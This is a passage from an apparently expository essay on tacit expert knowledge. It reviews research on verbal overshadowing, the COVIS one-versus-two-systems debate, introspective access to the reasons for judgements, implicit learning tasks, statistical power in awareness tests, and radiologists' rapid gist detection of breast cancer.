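CLARION tests a rule against what happens in the minefield, not against what goes on in the network, so a rule that survives is good advice but may not accurately explain why the network steered left. Likewise, when an expert reflects on her successes and comes up with a maxim that works, it may not accurately explain why she acted as she did. CLARION can also write rules only in terms of the inputs its programmers gave it, such as the distance to a mine. A radiologist responding to a texture she has no word for needs a way to pick it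 out before she can state a rule about it, and CLARION does not model that step.

### When describing a face makes it harder to recognise

Putting a skill into words can also interfere with it. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, participants watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called the effect verbal overshadowing.

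Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories with a plan fixed in advance. Participants who described the robber immediately after the video identified him 4 percentage points less often than the control group, while the difference was 16 points for those who waited 20 minutes before describing him. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the first report suggested.

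The cause is less clear. People may recognise a face as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and the incomplete, partly wrong description may then compete with their visual memory. Or the effort of describing the face may make them more cautious about choosing someone. The robber was in every lineup, and participants could also answer that he was not there, so greater caution alone would lower the number of correct choices.

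Both explanations differ from Polanyi's. His pianist stumbles *while* she attends to her fingers, whereas these participants had finished writing before they saw the lineup. Describing something may also not harm experts' recognition in the same way. In a 1996 study of wine tasting, Joseph Melcher and Schooler found that describing a wine harmed later recognition among regular drinkers without training, but not among trained experts. The harm may arise when people perceive more than they have words for. If so, writing a report may harm radiologists' recognition less than describing a stranger harms a witness's, because radiologists have standard terms for the edges and shapes of lesions. Results from robbery videos alone cannot establish this.

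### Rules that people can say and boundaries that they cannot

All these accounts assume that explicit and tacit knowledge can affect each other, but they leave open whether the brain has separate systems for learning them. Much of the debate on that question concerns a simple laboratory task in which people sort pictures into two categories and hear after each answer whether they were right.

The pictures might be lines that vary in length and tilt. In a rule-based task, the correct answer follows from a rule that is easy to state, such as "long lines are A". In an information-integration task, the boundary between the categories runs diagonally across a graph of length against tilt. The learner has to weigh length against tilt, and because the two have no common unit, no natural sentence describes the boundary. People can still learn to sort the lines accurately. The experimenter, who drew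 the boundary, can write its equation, so this knowledge is tacit only in the weak sense that the learner cannot state it. The section "How well people can report the basis of their judgements" discusses the separate question of whether learners are really unaware of what they have learned in such tasks.

In 1998, the psychologist Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed a theory called COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". The verbal system holds a possible rule in working memory, tries it out and replaces it if it fails. The implicit system, which Ashby now usually calls procedural, links regions of the graph directly to responses. *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning* describes how this system learns those links. When a response turns out to be correct, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the recently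 active connections between the visual areas and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. If the feedback comes too late, the trace of that activity has faded and the connections do not change.

Both systems suggest an answer on every trial, and COVIS needs a way to choose between them. Ashby (2026), in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, sets out the original rule: the verbal system responds if

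θ_E *H*_E ≥ θ_P *H*_P

and the procedural system responds otherwise. *H* is a system's confidence, measured by how far the picture lies from that system's boundary. θ is a weight that rises when the system's suggestion is right and falls when it is wrong. The weights start at 0.99 for the verbal system and 0.01 for the procedural one, because people nearly always begin by looking for a rule. Suppose that after some practice the weights are 0.6 and 0.9, and that for a particular line the confidences are 2 and 3. The products are 1.2 and 2.7, so the procedural system answers.

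The main evidence for two systems is a set of dissociations, in which a change to the experiment affects one task more than the other. Delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds harms learning in the integration task, but even a ten-second delay does not harm learning in the rule-based task. Occupying working memory with a second task interferes more with the rule-based task. Humans and monkeys learn the rule-based task faster than the integration task, whereas pigeons and rats learn both at the same rate, as one would expect if they had no verbal system to speed up the rule-based task. Ashby counts more than 30 such dissociations.

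### One system or two

A dissociation between two tasks is weaker evidence for two learning systems than it seems. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) repeated one that two-system researchers had considered especially strong. Students sorted 600 rectangles of green dots, which differed in their size and dot density. Some students got feedback after each answer, and others got it for six answers at a time. In the rule-based task, where only size mattered, average accuracy over the last 100 trials was 85% with immediate feedback and 84% with deferred feedback. In the information-integration task, it fell from 82% to 71%.

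Deferring feedback could reduce accuracy more in the integration task than in the easier task even if both depend on a single quantity, the amount learned. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, argue that attributing the difference to a system that only the integration task uses assumes a straight-line relation between learning and accuracy. If accuracy in the easier task has nearly levelled off, a small loss of learning would lower it by one point there and by eleven in the harder task.

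State-trace analysis avoids the assumption. The researcher plots accuracy in one task against accuracy in the other for each condition, then checks whether all the points could lie on one curve that never falls. They could if the conditions come in the same order in both tasks. Edmunds and colleagues' two conditions do, because accuracy was lower in both tasks when feedback was deferred. Ruling out a single quantity would require accuracy to rise in one task and fall in the other, beyond what chance would explain.

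Stephens and colleagues applied the test to experiments from 28 papers that supporters of COVIS had cited as key evidence. Most of the dissociations disappeared. An earlier study, *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning* (Newell, Dunn and Kalish, 2010), examined how a second task that uses working memory affects category learning. Explaining the original data seemed to require two quantities, but three modified replications pointed to one.

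Ashby (2019) replied in *State-trace analysis is misinterpreted and misapplied* that a single curve does not rule out two systems. State-trace analysis counts the quantities that vary in an experiment, not the systems in the brain, and a mind with two systems can easily produce one curve. Ashby also argued that the 63 experiments should be judged together, just as one head proves little about a coin but 63 in a row would be strong evidence that it is biased. COVIS had predicted many of the results in advance, whereas the main single-system rival, in which people compare each picture with remembered examples, made no prediction about them.

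Ashby is right about the single curve, and predictions made in advance deserve credit. But the coin comparison works only if each result is more likely with two systems than with one. If the integration task is just harder, deferred feedback should hurt it more whether there is one system or two, so repeating that result does not help to decide between them. Experiments that occupy working memory with a second job are more informative, because in them the *easier* task suffers more. Newell and colleagues' replications of one such experiment pointed to a single resource, which is awkward for COVIS, though Ashby cites other experiments in which the easier task suffered more.

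Edmunds and colleagues then tested whether difficulty explains the effect of deferred feedback. They used a rule that involves two features, such as "short, upright lines are A and everything else is B". People can put this rule into words, so COVIS assigns it to the verbal system, but it requires attention to both features, as the integration task does. With lines, deferring feedback harmed the two tasks about equally, which fits the difficulty explanation. With dot-filled rectangles, accuracy fell from 84% to 70% in the integration task but only from 76% to 72% in the two-feature rule task, a drop that could be due to chance.

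The analysis excluded 11 of the 20 students in the deferred integration group because they had not learned the task, so the 70% is based on nine people. However, a replication at another university excluded only three of 24 and found nearly the same result. COVIS does not explain why dots and lines should differ, and the difficulty account does not explain why the two-feature rule should be safe with dots.

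Other evidence is also mixed. Carpenter's *COVIS and Category Learning* reports a brain-imaging study in which the hippocampus, a region important for conscious memory, was more active during the integration task than during the rule-based one. COVIS predicts the opposite. *Asking the right questions*, a review of the field's methods, warns that a task rarely engages only one process, so researchers cannot assume that everyone who does an integration task is learning procedurally.

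In a 2026 paper, Ashby maintains that the evidence for multiple systems is overwhelming, but rejects COVIS's method of choosing between them. In one experiment, a one-feature rule was best for some pictures and the procedural strategy was best for the rest. People could have been right every time by switching between the two, while a simple rule gave 90% accuracy. Only two of 53 people appeared to switch from trial to trial, and most kept the rule. Ashby simulated several alternative methods of choosing between the systems. Those that matched human behaviour changed to the procedural system only when the rule was doing badly and the procedural system, which had been learning in the background, was already doing well.

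If this is right, a rule that works fairly well can keep a better skill from taking over, which one would not expect from the Dreyfus stages. But the participants had 1,200 trials, not years of practice, and another of Ashby's benchmarks is based on just ten people. The analysis also infers each person's strategy from the boundary that best fits their answers. In simulations by Edmunds et al., this method misidentified strategies often enough that a single process could explain a dissociation that had seemed to support COVIS.

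Recent work on neural networks suggests that the choice between one system and two may be too simple. A trained network can learn by changing its weights over many examples (in-weight learning) or by picking up a pattern from examples in its current input while its weights stay fixed (in-context learning). *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* argues that these two ways of learning have different properties and compete with each other, so a single network can produce the kind of dissociations that led psychologists to propose separate systems. They compete because a network that has picked up the pattern from its current input makes few errors, so its weights change very little.

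## How well people can report the basis of their judgements

People who learn to sort tilted lines along a diagonal boundary cannot describe the boundary, but they may still be aware of part of what they have learned. To find out how much, researchers need to measure both what influenced a person's judgement and what the person can report. They usually establish the influence by changing a cue and seeing whether the judgement changes. What the person can report depends heavily on how researchers ask. Someone who has no answer to "How did you decide?" may still be able to pick the right reason from a list.

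### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test disguised as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

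Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments. They were not sure what caused it, but suggested that shoppers look from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen everything.

People sometimes misjudge what has influenced them. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After Maier casually set one cord swinging, many soon solved the problem by tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one find the solution. All of those people said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

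Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than remembering how they made it. People who preferred one pair of stockings would therefore cite its knit or weave but not its place on the table, which does not seem a plausible reason. If they are right, someone who only hears about the situation should give the same reasons as the person who made the choice.

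An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction, which the stocking survey had not done. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Different versions included or left out five details, such as her good looks, her excellent academic record and a cup of coffee she had spilled on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would affect someone's judgements.

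Participants and observers gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Both groups were accurate about the intelligence rating, where the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the participants' reports had very little relation to the true effects, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate.

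Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. They reversed Polanyi's remark, writing that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

The experiment is weaker than those correlations suggest. Each participant read only one version of the application, so the researchers could calculate how the spilled coffee changed the average rating but not how it changed any one person's. A participant who was put off by the coffee and correctly said so would have looked wrong if other people had found it endearing. Each correlation also rests on only five details. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not show how often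 people are wrong in ordinary life.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, whereas position on the table was a cause of that process. A shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing one pair without knowing what caused the choice. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it would not help the radiologist's colleagues, who want to know which feature of the image caused her unease.

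### Letter strings and the rules behind them

In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber began to study whether people can report knowledge they have built up from many examples. He used an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down their letters produces a grammatical string. In Reber's 1967 experiment, participants memorised some of these strings without knowing that there were any rules. He then told them that rules existed, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. According to *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997), participants were right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and many later experiments have confirmed that people can do better than chance.

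People who learn to sort strings from examples are much worse at explaining how they do it than at sorting them. In a 1991 experiment by Dienes, Donald Broadbent and Berry, participants sorted 100 strings, getting 63% right, and then described their rules as fully as they could. When the researchers applied those rules to the same task, they got 53% right. In another experiment, by Robert Mathews and colleagues, participants explained how to sort the strings, and people who had never seen the training strings followed a transcript of the explanations. Those people did better than chance but consistently worse than the participants who had instructed them.

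The gap almost disappears when researchers ask for something easier than a set of rules. Don Dulany and colleagues asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. They could predict each person's sorting score almost exactly from how well the marked parts distinguished right strings from wrong ones, which suggests that people could point to what they were relying on.

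In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) proposed that participants had mostly learned which pairs of letters can occur together. As this predicts, participants did very badly, though slightly better than chance, on ungrammatical strings in which every pair was permitted but some pairs were in the wrong place. Their ability to recognise permitted pairs was also good enough to account for their scores in the standard task. On this account, participants could not state Reber's grammar because they had never learned it. They had instead learned many fragments, which they could recognise more easily than recite.

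Knowledge of letter pairs cannot fully explain what people learn, however. Dienes and Berry cite experiments in which people trained on whole strings could apply what they had learned to strings made of different symbols, while people trained only on pairs could not.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions partly because they use different tests. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* observes that those who believe people have knowledge they cannot access typically ask them to describe what they know, while those who doubt it use tests more like recognition. The grammar learners' knowledge was tacit, but they could reveal much of it by pointing. Similarly, a radiologist who cannot explain why an image makes her uneasy may be able to circle the part responsible.

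### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used a task in which people learn by acting. In one version, a participant runs a simulated sugar factory and tries to keep its output at 9,000 tons by changing the number of workers. The output follows an equation that participants never see:

*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

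Here *P*ₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, *W*ₜ is the new number of workers in hundreds, and *P*ₜ₋₁ is the previous output. The program keeps *P* between 1 and 12, and on about two turns in three it adds or subtracts 1 at random. Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the participant hires 900 workers. Without the random change, the output will be 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If she keeps all 900, the output will fall back to 6,000 tons on the next turn, which is not how people expect a factory to behave.

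Practice made participants better at controlling the output but no better at answering written questions about how the system worked. Instruction improved their answers but not their control. Talking aloud during the task affected neither, except that it improved control in participants who had also received the instruction.

People who controlled the factory well were worse at answering the questions than those who controlled it badly, and some psychologists took this as a sign that conscious and unconscious learning work against each other. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, found a simpler explanation. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations. The questions could be about any of these, but someone who controls the factory well sees few of them. For example,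 a participant who reaches 8,000 tons and then keeps hiring 900 workers will, apart from the random changes, see the output alternate between 10,000 and 8,000. The researchers counted both as on target, so she would look very skilled after seeing very few of the combinations.

Buchner and colleagues asked 38 students to run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns. In each block, the students saw only about 20 different combinations on average. As predicted, the better controllers saw fewer combinations, and students who saw more answered more questions correctly. The questionnaire had therefore partly measured what people had seen rather than what they could put into words.

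This does not explain why instruction improved participants' answers but not their control. Those participants resemble Ryle's poor chess player, who could recite the maxims but not use them. The benefit of talking aloud after instruction suggests that they could use their new knowledge if something prompted them to recall it at each turn.

### When "unaware" means that the test was too weak

In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John set two conditions for claiming that people are unaware of what they have learned. The awareness test must cover the knowledge that improved their performance, and it must be sensitive enough to detect whatever they consciously know. The sugar-factory questions had trouble meeting the first condition. Sensitivity is the main problem in research on contextual cuing, a popular task for studying implicit learning.

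In a contextual cueing task, participants search a screen full of Ls for a T lying on its side and press a key to show which way it points. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. At the end, the experimenter shows them old and new arrangements and asks which ones they have seen before. If their answers are not significantly better than guessing, the experimenter usually concludes that they learned the arrangements unconsciously.

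A non-significant result can also mean that the experiment was too small. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies with 181 analyses of awareness tests. If all the participants had been guessing, about 5% of the results should have been significant by chance, but 21.5% were. The researchers could calculate an effect size for 96 of the analyses, which is the average difference from guessing divided by how much that difference varies between people. The pooled effect was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). When they removed every test that had been significant on its own, the pooled effect was still 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22), although each of the remaining tests would have counted individually as evidence that people were unaware.

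Single studies missed the effect because their samples were too small. The median number of participants was 16. With a sample of that size, the average effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 1/√16, or 0.25. To be significant in the usual two-sided test, the observed effect has to be about 2.13 times that, or 0.53. If the true effect is 0.31, the chance of detecting it (the study's power) is only about 0.21, so roughly four out of five such studies would report that participants were unaware. A study would need 84 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

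An effect of 0.31 could still reflect conscious memory, even if it seems small given how much faster people become at finding the T. A participant who clearly remembers two of the 12 recurring arrangements and guesses about the rest will say "old" to about 58% of the old arrangements and 50% of the new ones. In a simulation by Vadillo and colleagues, participants like this produced an effect of only 0.44, although they were fully conscious of what they remembered.

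Short tests are also more likely to miss real awareness. On a test with 24 yes-or-no questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score about ten percentage points up or down, which can easily hide a real difference from chance of a few points. In one experiment that Vadillo and colleagues cite, awareness scores were not significantly different from chance with 24 questions but were with 96.

Some researchers have tried to get round the problem by analysing only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If those people still find the T faster in old arrangements, their learning looks unconscious. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why this does not work. Every score consists of a true value plus some error, and by choosing the lowest scores, researchers pick out people who were unlucky on the test as well as people who knew nothing. Vadillo and colleagues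 illustrate this with a simulation in which a single quantity, *s*, stands for how well a person knows the arrangements and drives both measures:

- time saved in milliseconds = 100*s* + 30*e*₁
- awareness score = 0.30*s* + *e*₂

Here *s* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are separate random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulated participants save 100 milliseconds on average. Those who score zero or less on awareness still save about 70 milliseconds, even though the simulation contains no unconscious knowledge.

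Unreliable tests can also hide a relation between learning and awareness. A measure's reliability is, roughly, how closely its results would agree if the researcher took it again, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation researchers can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If these are 0.4 and 0.2, even a perfect relation will appear as a correlation of only 0.28. Small samples also make the estimate very imprecise. In one of the studies Vadillo and colleagues examined, the correlation was 0.42 and not significant, but its confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.77.

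*Unconscious or underpowered?* extends the criticism to probabilistic cuing, in which people learn that a target tends to appear in a certain part of the screen.

### The case for unconscious knowledge

Defenders of unconscious processing accept much of this. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, agree that nobody can safely select "unaware" participants without correcting for error. They examined awareness tests from 18 experiments on unconscious processing and found that only four met a common standard of reliability.

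But they point out that low reliability is to be expected if people really were unaware. A test is reliable when it consistently ranks some people above others, and if nobody knows anything, there are no real differences to rank. Low reliability therefore does not show that the participants were aware. Yaron and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the observed effect is larger than could arise purely from aware people who were misclassified as unaware. Researchers can use it to keep looking for unconscious effects, but it cannot make up for too few participants in old experiments.

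Dienes and Berry had already defended implicit learning in another way. They distinguished an objective threshold, below which people do no better than chance on a direct test of their knowledge, from a subjective threshold, below which they do not know that they know. People are below the subjective threshold if they beat chance while believing that they are guessing, or if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Someone who picks out 58% of the old arrangements but believes she is guessing has knowledge by the objective test but is unaware of it. Dienes and Berry thought most evidence for implicit learning should be interpreted this way, although they did not yet find the evidence convincing.

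The pooled result, better-than-chance recognition, shows that some participants consciously knew something about some arrangements, but not that this knowledge made them faster. It therefore doesn't establish Vadillo and colleagues' conclusion that the learning was conscious. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit awareness and unawareness, was also inconclusive. Most individual tests leaned towards unawareness, though none did so strongly, and some strongly favoured awareness.

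These experiments did not prove, as had been claimed, that people were wholly unaware of what they had learned. But knowledge can be tacit even if people are partly aware of it. Someone who vaguely recognises two arrangements out of 12 could not write down where the T will be, just as the grammar learners could not state rules that worked as well as their own judgement.

### Choosing a home by nine attributes

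*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that people *can* report the basis of their judgements. Its five studies included 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. In two of the studies, each participant made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table described both homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another study, people chose between real films, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

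Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each participant's 100 choices. In the standard model, a home's value is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by a weight, and the person tends to choose the home with the higher total. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen is worth 0.66 to her, so she should prefer it to one that scores 0.5 and 1.0, which is worth 0.575.

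Only about 40% of participants chose in this way. The others used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. The researchers therefore worked out which method best fitted each person's choices. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the standard model, which could make an accurate report from someone who used a shortcut look wrong.

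The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Without the participants who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at identifying their method. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

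Morris and colleagues also applied a demanding version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy that participants had not received. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' 0.80 and 0.57. People therefore knew something about their choices that an attentive observer could not infer.

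People may not get all of that knowledge from observing their own thoughts. Someone who has always hated small flats could infer that size mattered to her. Morris and colleagues think such inferences are unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. They accept that they have not ruled it out.

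The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. However, participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. An expert's confidence in her own explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right.

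### Cues without names

Morris and colleagues' participants could report how much weight they gave each attribute, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not notice the effect of position. The people choosing homes had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing, which Nisbett and Wilson had allowed might make reports more accurate. A bigger difference is that they saw every attribute printed in a table with its name beside it.

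The table divided each home into nine attributes, named them, and set them out so that people could read and think about them before choosing. A radiologist would have to do these things herself. The questionnaire then listed the same nine names, so participants only had to say how much each attribute had mattered. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may have less access to the influence of attributes that are presented less explicitly.

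A radiologist reading a mammogram is not given a list of features. Her visual system picks out edges and textures before she can consider them, and she may be aware only that a patch looks wrong. Nisbett and Wilson thought it would be absurd to ask people how far they had relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth, because such perceptual processing is almost entirely unconscious. If a texture she has no name for influenced the radiologist's judgement, she cannot give it a weight, and a questionnaire about shape, edges and density would not show that anything was missing. She might report her weights for those three features accurately and still leave out the cue that decided the case.

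A radiologist might credit the wrong feature when she explains a judgement. If people fill gaps in their self-knowledge with plausible causes, she may respond to a texture she has no name for but say that the edges bothered her, because ragged edges are a well-known reason for concern. One radiologist who called a patient back because a spot looked "so oval" may have named the real cue, or only the nearest one she had a word for. Researchers could find out by editing the image to make the spot less oval without changing its texture, and seeing whether she still wanted the patient back. Testing for a texture that nobody has thought of would be harder, because researchers would first have to guess what to change.

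## When expert intuition is accurate

A radiologist who cannot name the cue behind her unease may still be right about the patient. Researchers can test her accuracy without asking for her reasons, by comparing her judgements with the results of biopsies and later X-rays. In one series of experiments, radiologists saw each image so briefly that they had to rely on a first impression.

### Half a second with a mammogram

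Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 200 mammograms to 23 doctors who specialised in breast imaging. Each mammogram was of a single breast and appeared for half a second, then a white shape covered it to stop further visual processing. The doctor used a slider to score the image from 0 (confident that the breast was normal) to 100 (confident that it was abnormal). Nobody told the doctors whether they were right.

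The images came in five sets of 40. One set showed cancers that a biopsy had confirmed, and another came from women who were still free of cancer two years later. A third showed the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other. The last two sets dated from two years before a diagnosis, and radiologists had reported them as normal at the time. Looking back, experts could see a sign of the cancer in one of these sets but not in the other.

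Researchers usually score such judgements by the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of cancers a reader catches against the share of normal images she wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image, with ties counting as half. If two cancers score 70 and 40, and two normal images score 50 and 20, the cancer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect sorting gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a doctor's AUC doesn't change if she scores every image 20 points too high.

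The median doctor's AUC was 0.81 for the confirmed cancers, about 0.65 for the earlier images with a visible sign, and about 0.64 for the healthy breast opposite a cancer. It was only 0.555 for the earlier images without a visible sign, but 20 of the 23 doctors scored above 0.5.

That last result is easy to overrate. With 40 images on each side, luck typically moves one doctor's AUC about 0.065 up or down, so few of the 20 scores mean much individually. The evidence is that nearly all of them fell on the same side of 0.5. But all the doctors saw the same images, so they would all have done well if the 40 healthy women happened to have unusually harmless-looking breasts. Brennan and colleagues checked that the effect did not depend on one or two striking images and that breast density did not differ significantly between the sets, but settling the question would require new images.

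The doctors' success does not seem to come from lucky sightings of the tumour, because their scores did not depend on the lesion's size or its distance from the centre of the screen, where they had been looking. In an earlier experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists who had glimpsed a mammogram could tell abnormal from normal, but did no better than chance when they tried to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. Brennan and colleagues compare this to glancing at a bookshelf and seeing that it holds textbooks, without learning where any particular book is. The people in Reber's experiments could point to the part of a letter string that looked wrong, but these radiologists could not point to an abnormality because they were apparently responding to something spread across the whole breast.

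### What a glimpse adds to a careful reading

In a clinic, a radiologist looks at a case for much longer than half a second, and her first impression might just be a rough version of her final opinion. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, tested this with 19 radiologists and 60 cases, 19 of them cancers. The radiologists first scored each case from a half-second view. Later, unaware that they had already seen the cases, they read them in the usual way and rated them from 1 (no significant abnormality) to 5 (malignant). The average AUC was 0.77 for the half-second views and 0.90 for the usual readings.

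Both scores tend to be higher for cancers than for normal cases, so they would be correlated across the whole collection even if they were unrelated within each group. Gandomkar and colleagues therefore looked at cancers and normal cases separately. Among the cancers, the correlation between the glimpse score and the careful rating was 0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). Among the normal cases it was 0.24, so a breast that looked abnormal at a glance tended to get a slightly higher careful rating. First impressions may therefore contribute to false alarms.

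The glimpse scores separated cancers from normal cases, and among the cancers they were unrelated to the careful ratings. The zero correlation alone would not show that the glimpse is useful, because random numbers would give the same result. Together, the two findings suggest that the scores should miss different cancers, so combining them should help. Multiplying each radiologist's two scores together raised the AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two of the 19.

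In a second experiment, Gandomkar and colleagues combined glimpses with a computer program. They collected the scores that 53 radiologists gave after half-second glimpses of 80 cases: 20 cancers, 40 with benign findings and 20 normal. They also ran the cases through a neural network that scans a mammogram patch by patch for local signs of cancer. A much simpler program, a support vector machine, learned to combine the network's score with the glimpse score. To test it fairly, the researchers trained it on 79 cases, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every case.

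| Score | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average glimpse score of 53 radiologists | 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| Both combined | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.94 |

The intervals overlap heavily, but the improvement could still be real, because all three scores come from the same cases and an unusually hard set would lower all of them. With only 20 cancers, though, the size of the gain is very uncertain. Cancers were also far more common than in screening, and half of the cases were benign, and other readers had found many of these suspicious.

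A clinic can't ask 53 radiologists to glance at every mammogram, so the results for individual radiologists matter more. Adding one radiologist's glimpse scores improved the network's AUC for 34 of the 53, and the change ranged from a loss of about 6% to a gain of 14%. Radiologists who were good at glimpsing helped most, but the researchers used the same 80 cases to identify them and to measure the gain, so some may have been lucky. The network also concentrated on local signs, and a glimpse might add less to a network that made better use of the texture of the whole breast.

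### Unsteady readers and measurable textures

In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 readers score the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. They measured each reader's consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a reader gives every image the same score both times. The median was 0.52, and only three readers exceeded 0.7. This much inconsistency would shrink a real correlation by a little over a quarter, so it cannot explain why ratings made after a glimpse and careful ratings were almost unrelated among the cancers.

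When the researchers averaged the scores of all 39 readers, the averages from the two rounds agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96. Something in the images therefore produces the impression consistently, although any one reader picks it up only some of the time. This also helps explain why the average judgement of 53 radiologists improved the neural network more dependably than individual judgements did.

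A strong impression was more informative than a weak one. The collection contained 40 cancers, 40 normal images and 80 earlier images of women who were later diagnosed. The 20 images that a reader scored highest included, on average, 11 cancers and two normal images. The 20 scored lowest included five cancers and four normal images, so a first impression that raised no alarm was not a reason to stop looking.

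Even a strong impression would usually be a false alarm in screening. A cancer was 5.5 times as likely as a normal image to be among a reader's top 20. If one woman in 200 has cancer, a signal of that strength raises a woman's chance of having it from 0.5% to about 2.7%.

For the earlier images without a visible sign, the average AUC was 0.54 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. The 2018 result still needs independent confirmation, because these appear to be the same images. The published counts of breast density, lesion type and lesion position match exactly.

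Researchers have begun to identify what the readers respond to. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, collected glimpse scores for 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers who had done well in earlier tests. For each image, they calculated 130 numbers describing the brightness of its points and how the brightness of neighbouring points is related. They trained a program on these numbers to distinguish the quarter of images with the highest average glimpse scores from the quarter with the lowest.

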